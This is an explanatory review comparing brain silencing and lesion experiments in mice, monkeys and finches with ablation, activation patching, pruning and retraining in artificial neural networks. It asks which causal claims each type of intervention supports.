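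It is also unclear whether the lesioned mice ever had a deficit, because the researchers could not test them in the first hours. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that silencing and lesions are equivalent when matched for time. It is weaker evidence against homeostatic regulation, because the downstream circuits may have had less to adjust to under the flickering light than after a complete loss of input.

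### Silencing visual cortex in three stages

Quintana and colleagues used the same light-controlled tool throughout to silence V1, the primary visual cortex, in mice, and changed only how long the light stayed on. The mice licked for water when a striped patch appeared on a screen. The patch varied in contrast, and a quarter of trials had no patch, which showed how often the mice licked by mistake. The researchers measured each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which its rate of licking was halfway between its lowest and highest levels.

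The first experiments confirmed that the usual methods, permanent removal and brief silencing, gave conflicting results. Seven mice that lost the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side needed much more contrast to do the task the next day, then improved over the following week without fully returning to normal. Removing touch cortex in other mice had a far smaller effect, so surgery alone did not cause the deficit. Many neurons had died in the part of the thalamus that supplies V1, which might explain why some of the deficit remained. In a separate group, brief silencing of V1 also caused a large deficit.

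In the main experiment, 13 mice had a protein in the excitatory neurons of left V1 that silenced those neurons under blue light. An eye patch, a second light and a cover around the implant kept the mice from using the blue light as a cue.

| Stage | Light over V1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, six days | On for a random third of trials, for about two seconds each | Mice needed much more contrast on silenced trials |
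| Second, six days | On for the whole session, 57 minutes on average | Mice recovered much of their sensitivity while V1 was silenced |
| Third, four days in the analysis | On for a third of trials again | The deficit on silenced trials returned |

A transition day separated each stage from the next. On the first transition day, the mice had single-trial silencing for half the session and continuous silencing for the other half. They did not perform significantly better during continuous silencing than during single-trial silencing, so a half-session without V1 was not enough for a clear recovery.

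The mice's performance on the first full day of continuous silencing is less certain, because the paper's text and a figure legend conflict. According to the text, their threshold no longer differed significantly from normal (P = 0.12), but according to the legend, it was still worse (P < 0.01). According to the abstract of the 2023 version of *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, recovery took one to two days. By the sixth day, the threshold was clearly better than on the silenced trials that followed and did not differ significantly from the threshold on trials without light.

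The mice relapsed just as fast. On the second transition day, V1 was silent throughout the first half of the session and on only a third of trials in the second half. In that second half, the mice already did significantly worse on silenced trials than on the others. By the fourth day of the last stage, the deficit was about as large as it had been before they recovered.

### Why the relapse suggests that V1 instructs

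Quintana and colleagues compare three explanations for the recovery. In the first, V1 is permissive and another area, such as the superior colliculus, detects the patch. That area stops working when V1 is silenced, then recovers by homeostatic regulation. Once it no longer needs V1's activity, silencing V1 again should not impair detection.

The second explanation is that the mice permanently relearn the task using another circuit. Silencing V1 again should then be harmless for the same reason, so the relapse counts against both explanations.

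The third is that V1 normally supplies the information for the decision, and the mice use another source only when V1 has been unavailable for long enough. When V1 works again, they return to it, even though it fails on a third of trials. Quintana and colleagues therefore call V1 the default circuit for this task. They use "instructive" in its broader sense, since the mice can get much of the same information elsewhere.

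The recovery seems to have lasted overnight with V1 active, yet it did not protect the mice when V1 was silenced for single trials. The researchers let V1 work normally outside the task every day, partly to test whether homeostatic regulation reversed itself when V1 worked again. If the downstream circuit had lost its adjustment overnight, the mice should have started each continuous session badly and then improved. Instead, they detected the patch about as often in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous day's session (P = 0.82).

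This is the paper's best argument, because slow homeostatic regulation can't easily explain its two results together. An adjustment that survives overnight should still be there when single-trial silencing begins the next day. A learned strategy that the mice use only when V1 is silent for long periods would explain both results more easily.

### How much the three stages can show

A faster kind of adjustment could still produce the same pattern. Suppose the colliculus detects the patch and V1 only keeps the colliculus excitable. The colliculus might adjust to the low input within minutes during a session without V1. If V1 works on most trials in a session, the colliculus might instead adjust to the high input and fail whenever V1 suddenly stops. The mice would then recover and relapse even though V1 had never supplied information about the patch.

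The first fifth of a session lasted about 11 minutes, or some 75 trials, so averaging over it could hide a brief deficit at the start. Such a fast adjustment is less likely because, on the first transition day, mice remained impaired over half a session of continuous silencing. But the adjustment might have become faster after several days of repetition. The experiment measured only behaviour and V1 activity, but recordings from the colliculus at the start of each session could test this.

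Slow homeostatic regulation also had little time to occur. If a circuit downstream of V1 adjusted as fast as HVC's background activity did after the loss of Nif, with a time constant of 3.4 hours, it would complete only about a quarter of the change in a 57-minute session. V1 would then be active for the other 23 hours of the day, giving the circuit time to return to its earlier state.

The rapid recovery is therefore good evidence that the mice used something other than slow homeostatic regulation. It is weaker evidence about what V1 originally did and why the mice failed when the researchers first silenced it. Even if V1 was only permissive, the mice might have learned to work around its loss in long sessions and abandoned that strategy when V1 activity returned.

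Silencing V1 around the clock would give homeostatic regulation more time. Quintana and colleagues avoided this because keeping V1 silent in the home cage might itself reorganise V1 or the areas it projects to. That choice made it easier to attribute the recovery to the task, but it also made the experiment a poor model of a chronic lesion, after which the area never becomes active again.

The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, 40 minutes of continuous light reduced V1's firing by 76% on average when the patch had full contrast, and single-trial light reduced it by 83%. The remaining activity could have carried information about the patch, so the mice might have learned to respond to a weaker signal from V1 without using another area.

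This could also explain the relapse. In a session with V1 suppressed throughout, a mouse would benefit from licking at a weak signal. When V1 works on two-thirds of trials, licking at weak signals might produce too many mistaken licks, so the mouse would go back to waiting for a stronger signal and miss the patch on silenced trials. V1 would still be instructive on this explanation, but the mice would have recovered without another circuit taking over. The lesioned mice show that other circuits can support much of the behaviour, although those mice had about a week to improve and the silenced mice had only days.

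### Monkeys that adapt while neurons stay silent

Two monkeys adapted within an hour to silencing on single trials, although the relapse in the mice might suggest that animals cannot. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, the motion area, on a random half of trials. The neurons in each cluster preferred similar directions of motion. The monkeys watched moving dots and looked left or right to report the direction. On half of the trials they could also choose a third target, which gave a small but certain reward, so the researchers could tell when a monkey lacked confidence.

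Suppressing neurons that preferred one direction made the monkeys choose that direction less often. In ten long sessions, the bias over the first 500 trials was equivalent to 3.5% of the dots no longer moving in that direction. Later in those sessions, it fell to 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on confidence faded too. The light suppressed the neurons more strongly in the later trials, so weakening suppression does not explain why the effects faded.

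The effect also disappeared within a trial. It was clear when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds but absent when they lasted longer, even though the light suppressed the neurons equally at the start of both kinds of trial. Long and short trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not prepare for either.

These findings come from pooled trials in which the light had worked reasonably well. Most individual sessions, analysed as a whole, showed no reliable effect. The effects were small, partly because the light reached only a few hundred micrometres of MT. The fading is hard to attribute to rewards, because the monkeys earned about 4% more rewards on trials with light and so had no obvious incentive to stop using the suppressed neurons. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that downstream circuits detect the unusual activity and rely instead on other neurons in MT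 or on other visual areas.

The result exposes a problem with the three-stage test. If the mice had shown no deficit when single-trial silencing resumed, Quintana and colleagues would have inferred that V1 was probably permissive. Yet the monkeys lost their deficit during single-trial silencing of MT, even though Newsome and colleagues' recordings and stimulation experiments indicate that MT supplies information about motion. An animal can also learn to manage without an instructive area, so a relapse is more informative than the absence of one.

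The size of the silenced area may explain why the monkeys adapted and the mice did not. Most of the monkeys' MT still worked normally, so neighbouring neurons could supply much of the same information. In the mice, the light over V1 suppressed a large part of the area that represented the patch.

### Practice over several sessions

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced a larger area for longer. They studied LIP, a parietal area whose neurons stay active while a monkey decides where to look. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect of silencing LIP on such decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times as much cortex, on one side of the brain. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give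 neurons an artificial receptor that silenced them when the monkey received the drug clozapine.

Two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. During the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although recordings confirmed that LIP was still silent. Averaging over the whole session could easily have hidden the bias.

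In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next. LIP worked normally on the days between sessions, so the improvement lasted without continuous silencing, much as the mice's improvement lasted between continuous sessions. The fourth monkey showed no clear change across sessions, perhaps because the researchers varied the clozapine dose.

At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys chose between treats on their left and right, and still strongly preferred the one on the silenced side. Their decisions had recovered in the task they had practised, but this simple preference outside it had not. This is hard to explain if every circuit downstream of LIP had regained its balance, and it favours the idea that the monkeys learned to compensate through the task.

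In both monkey experiments, the number of trials increased with the time since silencing began, which makes the effect of practice hard to separate from the effect of time. The selective recovery makes practice the better explanation for LIP, but different downstream circuits could also have recovered at different speeds. A direct test of practice would still need monkeys that rested while LIP was silent.

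Brain imaging has identified some circuits that may have helped. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues in which monkeys with LIP silenced on one side chose freely between targets. When they chose a target on the affected side, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas became more active in both hemispheres. The extra activity may reflect compensation, but imaging alone cannot show that the monkeys needed it to make those choices.

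The monkeys' adaptation also raises the question of whether the rats that failed under muscimol would have improved with more practice, since their few short tests gave them little opportunity to learn to compensate. Researchers could give two groups of rats the same dose, let only one group practise the task over the following hours, and then test both while recordings confirmed that motor cortex was still silent. If only the rats that practised improved, practice would be responsible. If both groups improved equally, time alone would be enough, as it apparently was after the lesions.

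## What this means for switching off parts of artificial neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a problem much like Ölveczky's. A network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well, and after that they normally stay fixed. Nobody sets these values by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part of the network does. One way is to disable a part and see what the network can no longer do.

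Researchers took the idea of switching off parts of artificial neural networks from neuroscience. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, modelled their experiments on lesion studies, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation as the counterpart of a brain lesion. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the finch experiments by Otchy and colleagues as a warning against confusing a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, with its causal role, meaning what it does. They treat it as settled that silencing abolishes the behaviour by disrupting downstream areas, although the evidence for this is much stronger in finches than in rats. Their warning holds either way, because the same problem arises in artificial networks, where researchers can inspect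 every weight and activation.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or another value. The component can be a single unit, a whole layer, or an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text.

Activation patching is more selective, because it copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a common test sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The small language model GPT-2 correctly continues with "John". To find which attention heads keep track of the names, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence with other names and copy one head's activity between the two runs.

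*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The first uses the original sentence and the second uses the altered one. The third repeats one of these runs, but the researcher replaces one component's activity with its activity from the other run and lets the rest of the calculation proceed normally. Putting altered activity into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer, while putting original activity into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

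Neither method has the practical problems of muscimol or light, because the researcher changes only the intended numbers and nothing leaks into neighbouring units. But both are sudden. Training adjusted the later parts of the network to the component's usual values, and those parts must now handle a different value with the same weights. HVC is in a similar position in the first minutes after a finch loses Nif.

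### A network with one unit

Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x + a − 5), meaning x + a − 5 or zero, whichever is larger. The input x varies, but component a always equals 5. The two fives cancel, so the unit outputs x whenever x is positive.

| Intervention | Output when x = 3 | Output when x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set a to its mean, 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Remove a and reset the constant 5 to 0 | 3 | 8 |

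Setting a to zero abolishes the output for every x below 5. But a only holds the unit near its threshold, as steady excitation from Nif does in Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC. It contains no information, though a researcher who saw only the effect of setting it to zero might conclude that it helps to calculate x. Setting a to its mean changes nothing, because a was already at its mean. The last row resembles a recovered lesion, because a is permanently gone but the unit has a new threshold and behaves as it did before.

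The third and fourth rows give the same outputs because holding a at a constant value has the same effect as deleting a and adding that value to the unit's bias. Mean ablation therefore performs the lesion and the readjustment in one step.

Now suppose a signals whether a sentence is a question or a statement. It equals 7 for questions and 3 for statements, and the two are equally common, so its mean is still 5. x stays at 3 in the next table.

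| Intervention | Output for a question | Output for a statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set a to its mean, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove a and reset the constant 5 to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove a and retrain the unit to use another input, b | 5 | 1 |

Setting a to zero silences the unit, just as it did when a was constant, so zero ablation cannot distinguish the two cases. Mean ablation does distinguish them, because the unit stays active but no longer responds differently to questions and statements, and resetting the constant does not bring the difference back.

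The last row assumes that another input, b, equals 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and that the unit had been ignoring it. Retraining could turn the unit into max(0, x + 4b − 2), which gives the original outputs exactly, although a did supply the information in the original network. This is compensation, and a researcher who looked only at the recovered outputs could not tell it from the readjustment in the first table.

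### Very large constant activations in language models

Language models contain components much like the constant a. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of activations in these models are massive compared with the rest. In a typical middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations. At most four are massive, and the largest is around 10,000 times the median. The massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

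These activations are also nearly constant. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. They then measured accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

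Setting the four activations to zero made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity infinite and cut its accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting them to their mean left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. As a control, zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model therefore depends on these four activations being large but makes almost no use of their small variations. Sun and colleagues conclude that the four activations act as biases, and that later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them.

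Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows some of their results on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | About 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
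| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the component to its mean was harmless in all five models, but setting it to zero had effects ranging from slight to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. A component's size and constancy therefore do not show how much the rest of the network depends on it.

Networks can also learn to do without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed them by changing how the network normalises its activity, and the resulting models predicted text just as well. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they do not form if the network has explicit, learnable bias parameters, though Owen and colleagues found that this does not work in some models. Massive activations are therefore indispensable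 to some trained models but not to language modelling in general. This resembles the mismatch between sudden silencing and lesions, except that it compares separately trained networks rather than one network before and after recovery.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero has no special status inside a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component. Researchers therefore use several alternatives:

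- Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that differs only in the information of interest, such as the names in the sentence about Mary and John.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses whichever constant keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones.

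Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do harm by deleting information that the network was using, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense.

The one-unit network shows both kinds of harm. With x at 3, setting a to its mean makes the output wrong by 2 every time, an average squared error of 4. Resampling a gives the right output half the time. The other half of the time, the unit treats a question as a statement or the reverse, and the output is wrong by 4, so the average squared error is 8. Both methods remove the same information, and the extra error from resampling comes from false signals.

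The mean is not always the best constant either. If x is 0, the intact unit outputs 2 for questions and 0 for statements. Setting a to its mean, 5, gives an output of 0 for both and an average squared error of 2. Setting a to 6 gives an output of 1 for both and halves the error.

Optimal ablation always does at least as well as any other replacement that ignores the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average error cannot be lower than the error of the best constant in the mixture. Any additional error from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

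Li and Janson measured that extra error in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They ablated each attention head and each block that processes one position at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions moved.

| Replacement | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect, median component | Agreement with counterfactual ablation on which components matter most (1 = perfect) |
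|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, lost information accounted for only a little over a tenth of the damage from zero ablation. Ranking components by that damage would also give a noticeably different order from ranking them using matched sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise warn that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task.

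A drawback of optimal ablation is that it amounts to slight retraining, limited to a bias, because it uses the network's performance to find the best constant. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value of a component may convey something to the rest of the network.

Zero ablation is still useful if researchers draw only modest conclusions from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that it removes both a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In preliminary tests for that study, practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zero ablation. They treat a large effect only as evidence that the network needs the heads, in the sense that it does worse when they are removed completely.

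### Interventions that create unnatural states

Realistic values can still produce an unrealistic state. For example, in the one-unit network with a signal, a is always 3 or 7, so its mean of 5 never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in general.

Grant and colleagues begin with two activations that, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius r. A researcher takes the first activation from one input and the second from another. Each value is natural, but if both equal r, the combination lies √2 × r from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes allows such combinations. They then test three popular methods on trained networks and find that all three produce states that differ from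 the natural ones.

Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive for natural inputs of the relevant kind but affect the answer after an intervention. In their example, the outputs of three units add up to a score. A positive score means that the input belongs to class A, and each class contains two kinds of input. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, a common technique.

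| State of the network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works in both cases, but for the first kind of class B input, the answer changes only because of unit 3, which no natural input activates. The intervention's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the added difference is how the network represents class A. When the researchers moved the altered state back to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the score was no longer positive. Even the average of the two natural class A states has a score of 0, so the network may not classify an average of class A states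 as class A.

Testing an altered state in one context can also miss effects that appear in others. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that activity in unit 3 doesn't change the answer in some contexts but makes the network choose a third class in others. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and repeat the intervention in varied contexts.

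They also trained interventions to stay close to natural states. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. But they acknowledge that this lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways without eliminating it, and they have no general method for telling harmful differences from harmless ones.

Their examples show that such errors can happen but don't establish how often they mislead researchers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how common one kind of hidden pathway is in practice. It also offers a way to test methods for detecting such pathways. The researchers modified real models by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary test sentences, so they knew in advance which interventions would give misleading results.

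The state of the rest of the network matters even without a hidden pathway. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of patching one component also reflects its interactions with others. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others completely.

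### Readjusting a network after removing parts of it

Engineers often prune a network, permanently removing parts of it to make it smaller and faster. Their results are useful here because some engineers then repair the network without teaching it anything new.

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, studied image-classifying networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity using a mean and variance recorded during training. Removing many weights makes the activity vary less, but the network still rescales it using the recorded values. This loss of variance builds up from layer to layer. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, only about 7% is left at the end. The last layers then respond almost identically to every image. With 90% of its weights removed, one network put more than 99% of images in the same class.

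The researchers ran 6,400 training images through each pruned network and recorded the means and variances again. They changed no weights, and the procedure never used the correct answers.

| Network | Share of weights removed | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after recording new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 80% | Under 4.1% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 80% | 0.9% | 68.2% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 0.11% | 43.37% |
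| ResNet-20 | 90% | 11.79% | 49.16% |

This is the closest artificial counterpart to homeostatic regulation. Like the neurons in Otchy and colleagues' model, each channel adjusts to its own level of activity without any information about whether the network's answers are correct. Most of the collapse in the larger networks therefore came from a disturbance in the surviving parts, which could still do the task. As in recovery at rest, the network gets no feedback, though it does need typical images to process.

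Even after this recovery, both networks remained far below their original accuracy, which was 71.96% for MobileNet and 91.57% for ResNet-20. Presumably some of the removed weights did work that the others could not do. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports that a similar repair to a network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices recovered 85% of the loss in one case, but only 44% to 65% where pruning had also destroyed useful information.

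Language models benefit from similar repairs. In *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that when whole layers are removed, the next surviving layer receives activity of the wrong size, and that massive activations make the mismatch worse. They spread those extreme values across many channels and rescaled the activity, without training. LLaMA-3-8B then kept 94.15% of its question-answering performance after losing five layers, compared with 90.84% for the best earlier method. *Prune&Comp* (2025) uses a single scaling factor for the same purpose. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) converts the usual activity of the removed channels into a bias, the same repair as in the first toy table.

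These experiments show that a network can fail almost completely after losing some of its weights or layers, even though most of what it needs for the task is still there. They don't show what any particular component does, because they remove weights or layers chosen for seeming unimportant.

### Retraining a network after removing parts of it

Retraining is closer to practice, because it adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in its predictions. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes a small amount of retraining as a way to "heal" a language model that has lost some of its layers. Chen and colleagues trained only their patch, on 5,000 text samples, and raised the retained performance from 94.15% to 95.16%. Most of the recovery in their model therefore needed no retraining.

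A more revealing case is LayerNorm, a step in most language models that rescales the activity at each position in the text by that activity's own spread. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) first removed it from the smallest version of GPT-2 while continuing to train the model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing the changing spread with a fixed average.

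Removing every LayerNorm step at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues instead removed one at a time and trained the model in between. Its prediction error typically jumped after each removal and then settled. As a control, similar to a sham operation in surgery, they continued to train ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of training steps without removing anything. The largest model without LayerNorm ended with a prediction error of 2.505 on text like that used in training, compared with 2.480 for the control and 2.557 for the original model. Longer training did not close the small gap between the model without LayerNorm and the control.

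The researchers infer that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their results support the narrower claim that a model can learn to predict text almost as well without it. They do not show that LayerNorm did little in the original model, because retraining changed how the model works in several ways:

- In the original medium-sized model, the activity at the first token grew to about 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500.
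- The share of attention heads that directed at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%.
- The model became overconfident in its predictions.
- Three "confidence neurons", which adjust how certain the original model is, no longer had any effect.

The confidence neurons are the clearest evidence that LayerNorm served a function in the original model. They need LayerNorm to work, and the original model used the two together to regulate its confidence. Holding the neurons' activations at their mean made that model's predictions worse, but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm. The retrained model could do most of the same task without this mechanism, though it was a poorer judge of its own certainty. The neurons' effect also shrank in the control model, so extra training alone changed the result of ablating them.

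Retraining can also move a function elsewhere. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed the neurons most strongly associated with a concept, such as the names of places, and then retrained the models. In two small models, the concept had been concentrated in the last layer but became more prominent in earlier layers after retraining. This is much closer to a spare circuit taking over than to a disturbed circuit regaining its balance.

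### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

A network with frozen weights has no homeostasis, so an ablated network, unlike HVC after the loss of Nif, will give the same output for the same input however long the researcher waits. Some later components partly make up for a missing attention head within a single run, as Hu and colleagues note, but this leaves no lasting change. Quintana and colleagues' three-stage silencing test would reveal nothing in such a network, because it depends on an animal adapting and then relapsing.

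An artificial network recovers only if the researcher adjusts it, and the researcher chooses how. This is an advantage over experiments on animals, because researchers can change only the biases or only the recorded statistics and compare the result with full retraining from the same starting point.

Researchers who study artificial networks can also replace a silenced input with constant excitation of the same average strength, which nobody did in the finches. Mean ablation does almost exactly this and takes no longer than zero ablation.

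Retraining a network is a poor imitation of an animal's recovery. It can adjust every weight using the correct answers to millions of examples, so it may find a solution that the original network never contained. The rats' recovery without practice is therefore much stronger evidence that the surviving parts already held the skill than a network's good performance after heavy retraining.

### Which causal claim each intervention supports

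| Intervention | What a failure supports | What normal performance supports |
|---|---|---|
| Set the component to zero | The trained network depends on the component's output, perhaps only on its usual level | The network can do this task at once without the component |
| Set it to its mean | Its variation matters, unless the mean is itself an unnatural state | Its variation is not needed, though its usual level may be |
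| Use the best constant | No constant can replace it | A constant is enough |
| Patch in its activity from a matched input | The component carries a difference that affects the answer in this context | The answer does not depend on that difference passing through this component |
| Remove it and readjust biases or statistics | The surviving weights cannot do the task even with their activity rescaled | The surviving weights were enough, and the earlier failure was a disturbance |
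| Remove it and retrain | This amount and kind of training could not replace it | A network of this design can do the task without it |

Zero and mean ablation are most informative together. If a behaviour fails under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the component has a permissive role, as massive activations do. If the behaviour fails under both, the component more likely has an instructive role, but the researcher should check that mean ablation has not pushed the network into an unnatural state.

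A change in a predicted direction is better evidence of an instructive role than a failure is, as with the stimulation of monkeys' auditory cortex. If copying activity from a sentence about Anna makes the model answer "Anna", the component probably carries the name. This conclusion still rests on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) lists several, including that the copied activity has not activated a dormant parallel circuit and that the components under study account for every route to the answer.

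None of these tests shows that a circuit is the only one that can perform its task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated patching method to extract 75 circuits from five language models, all for copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits contained different connections depending on how common the tokens were, and even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different results. Yet connections found with common tokens also worked for rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.
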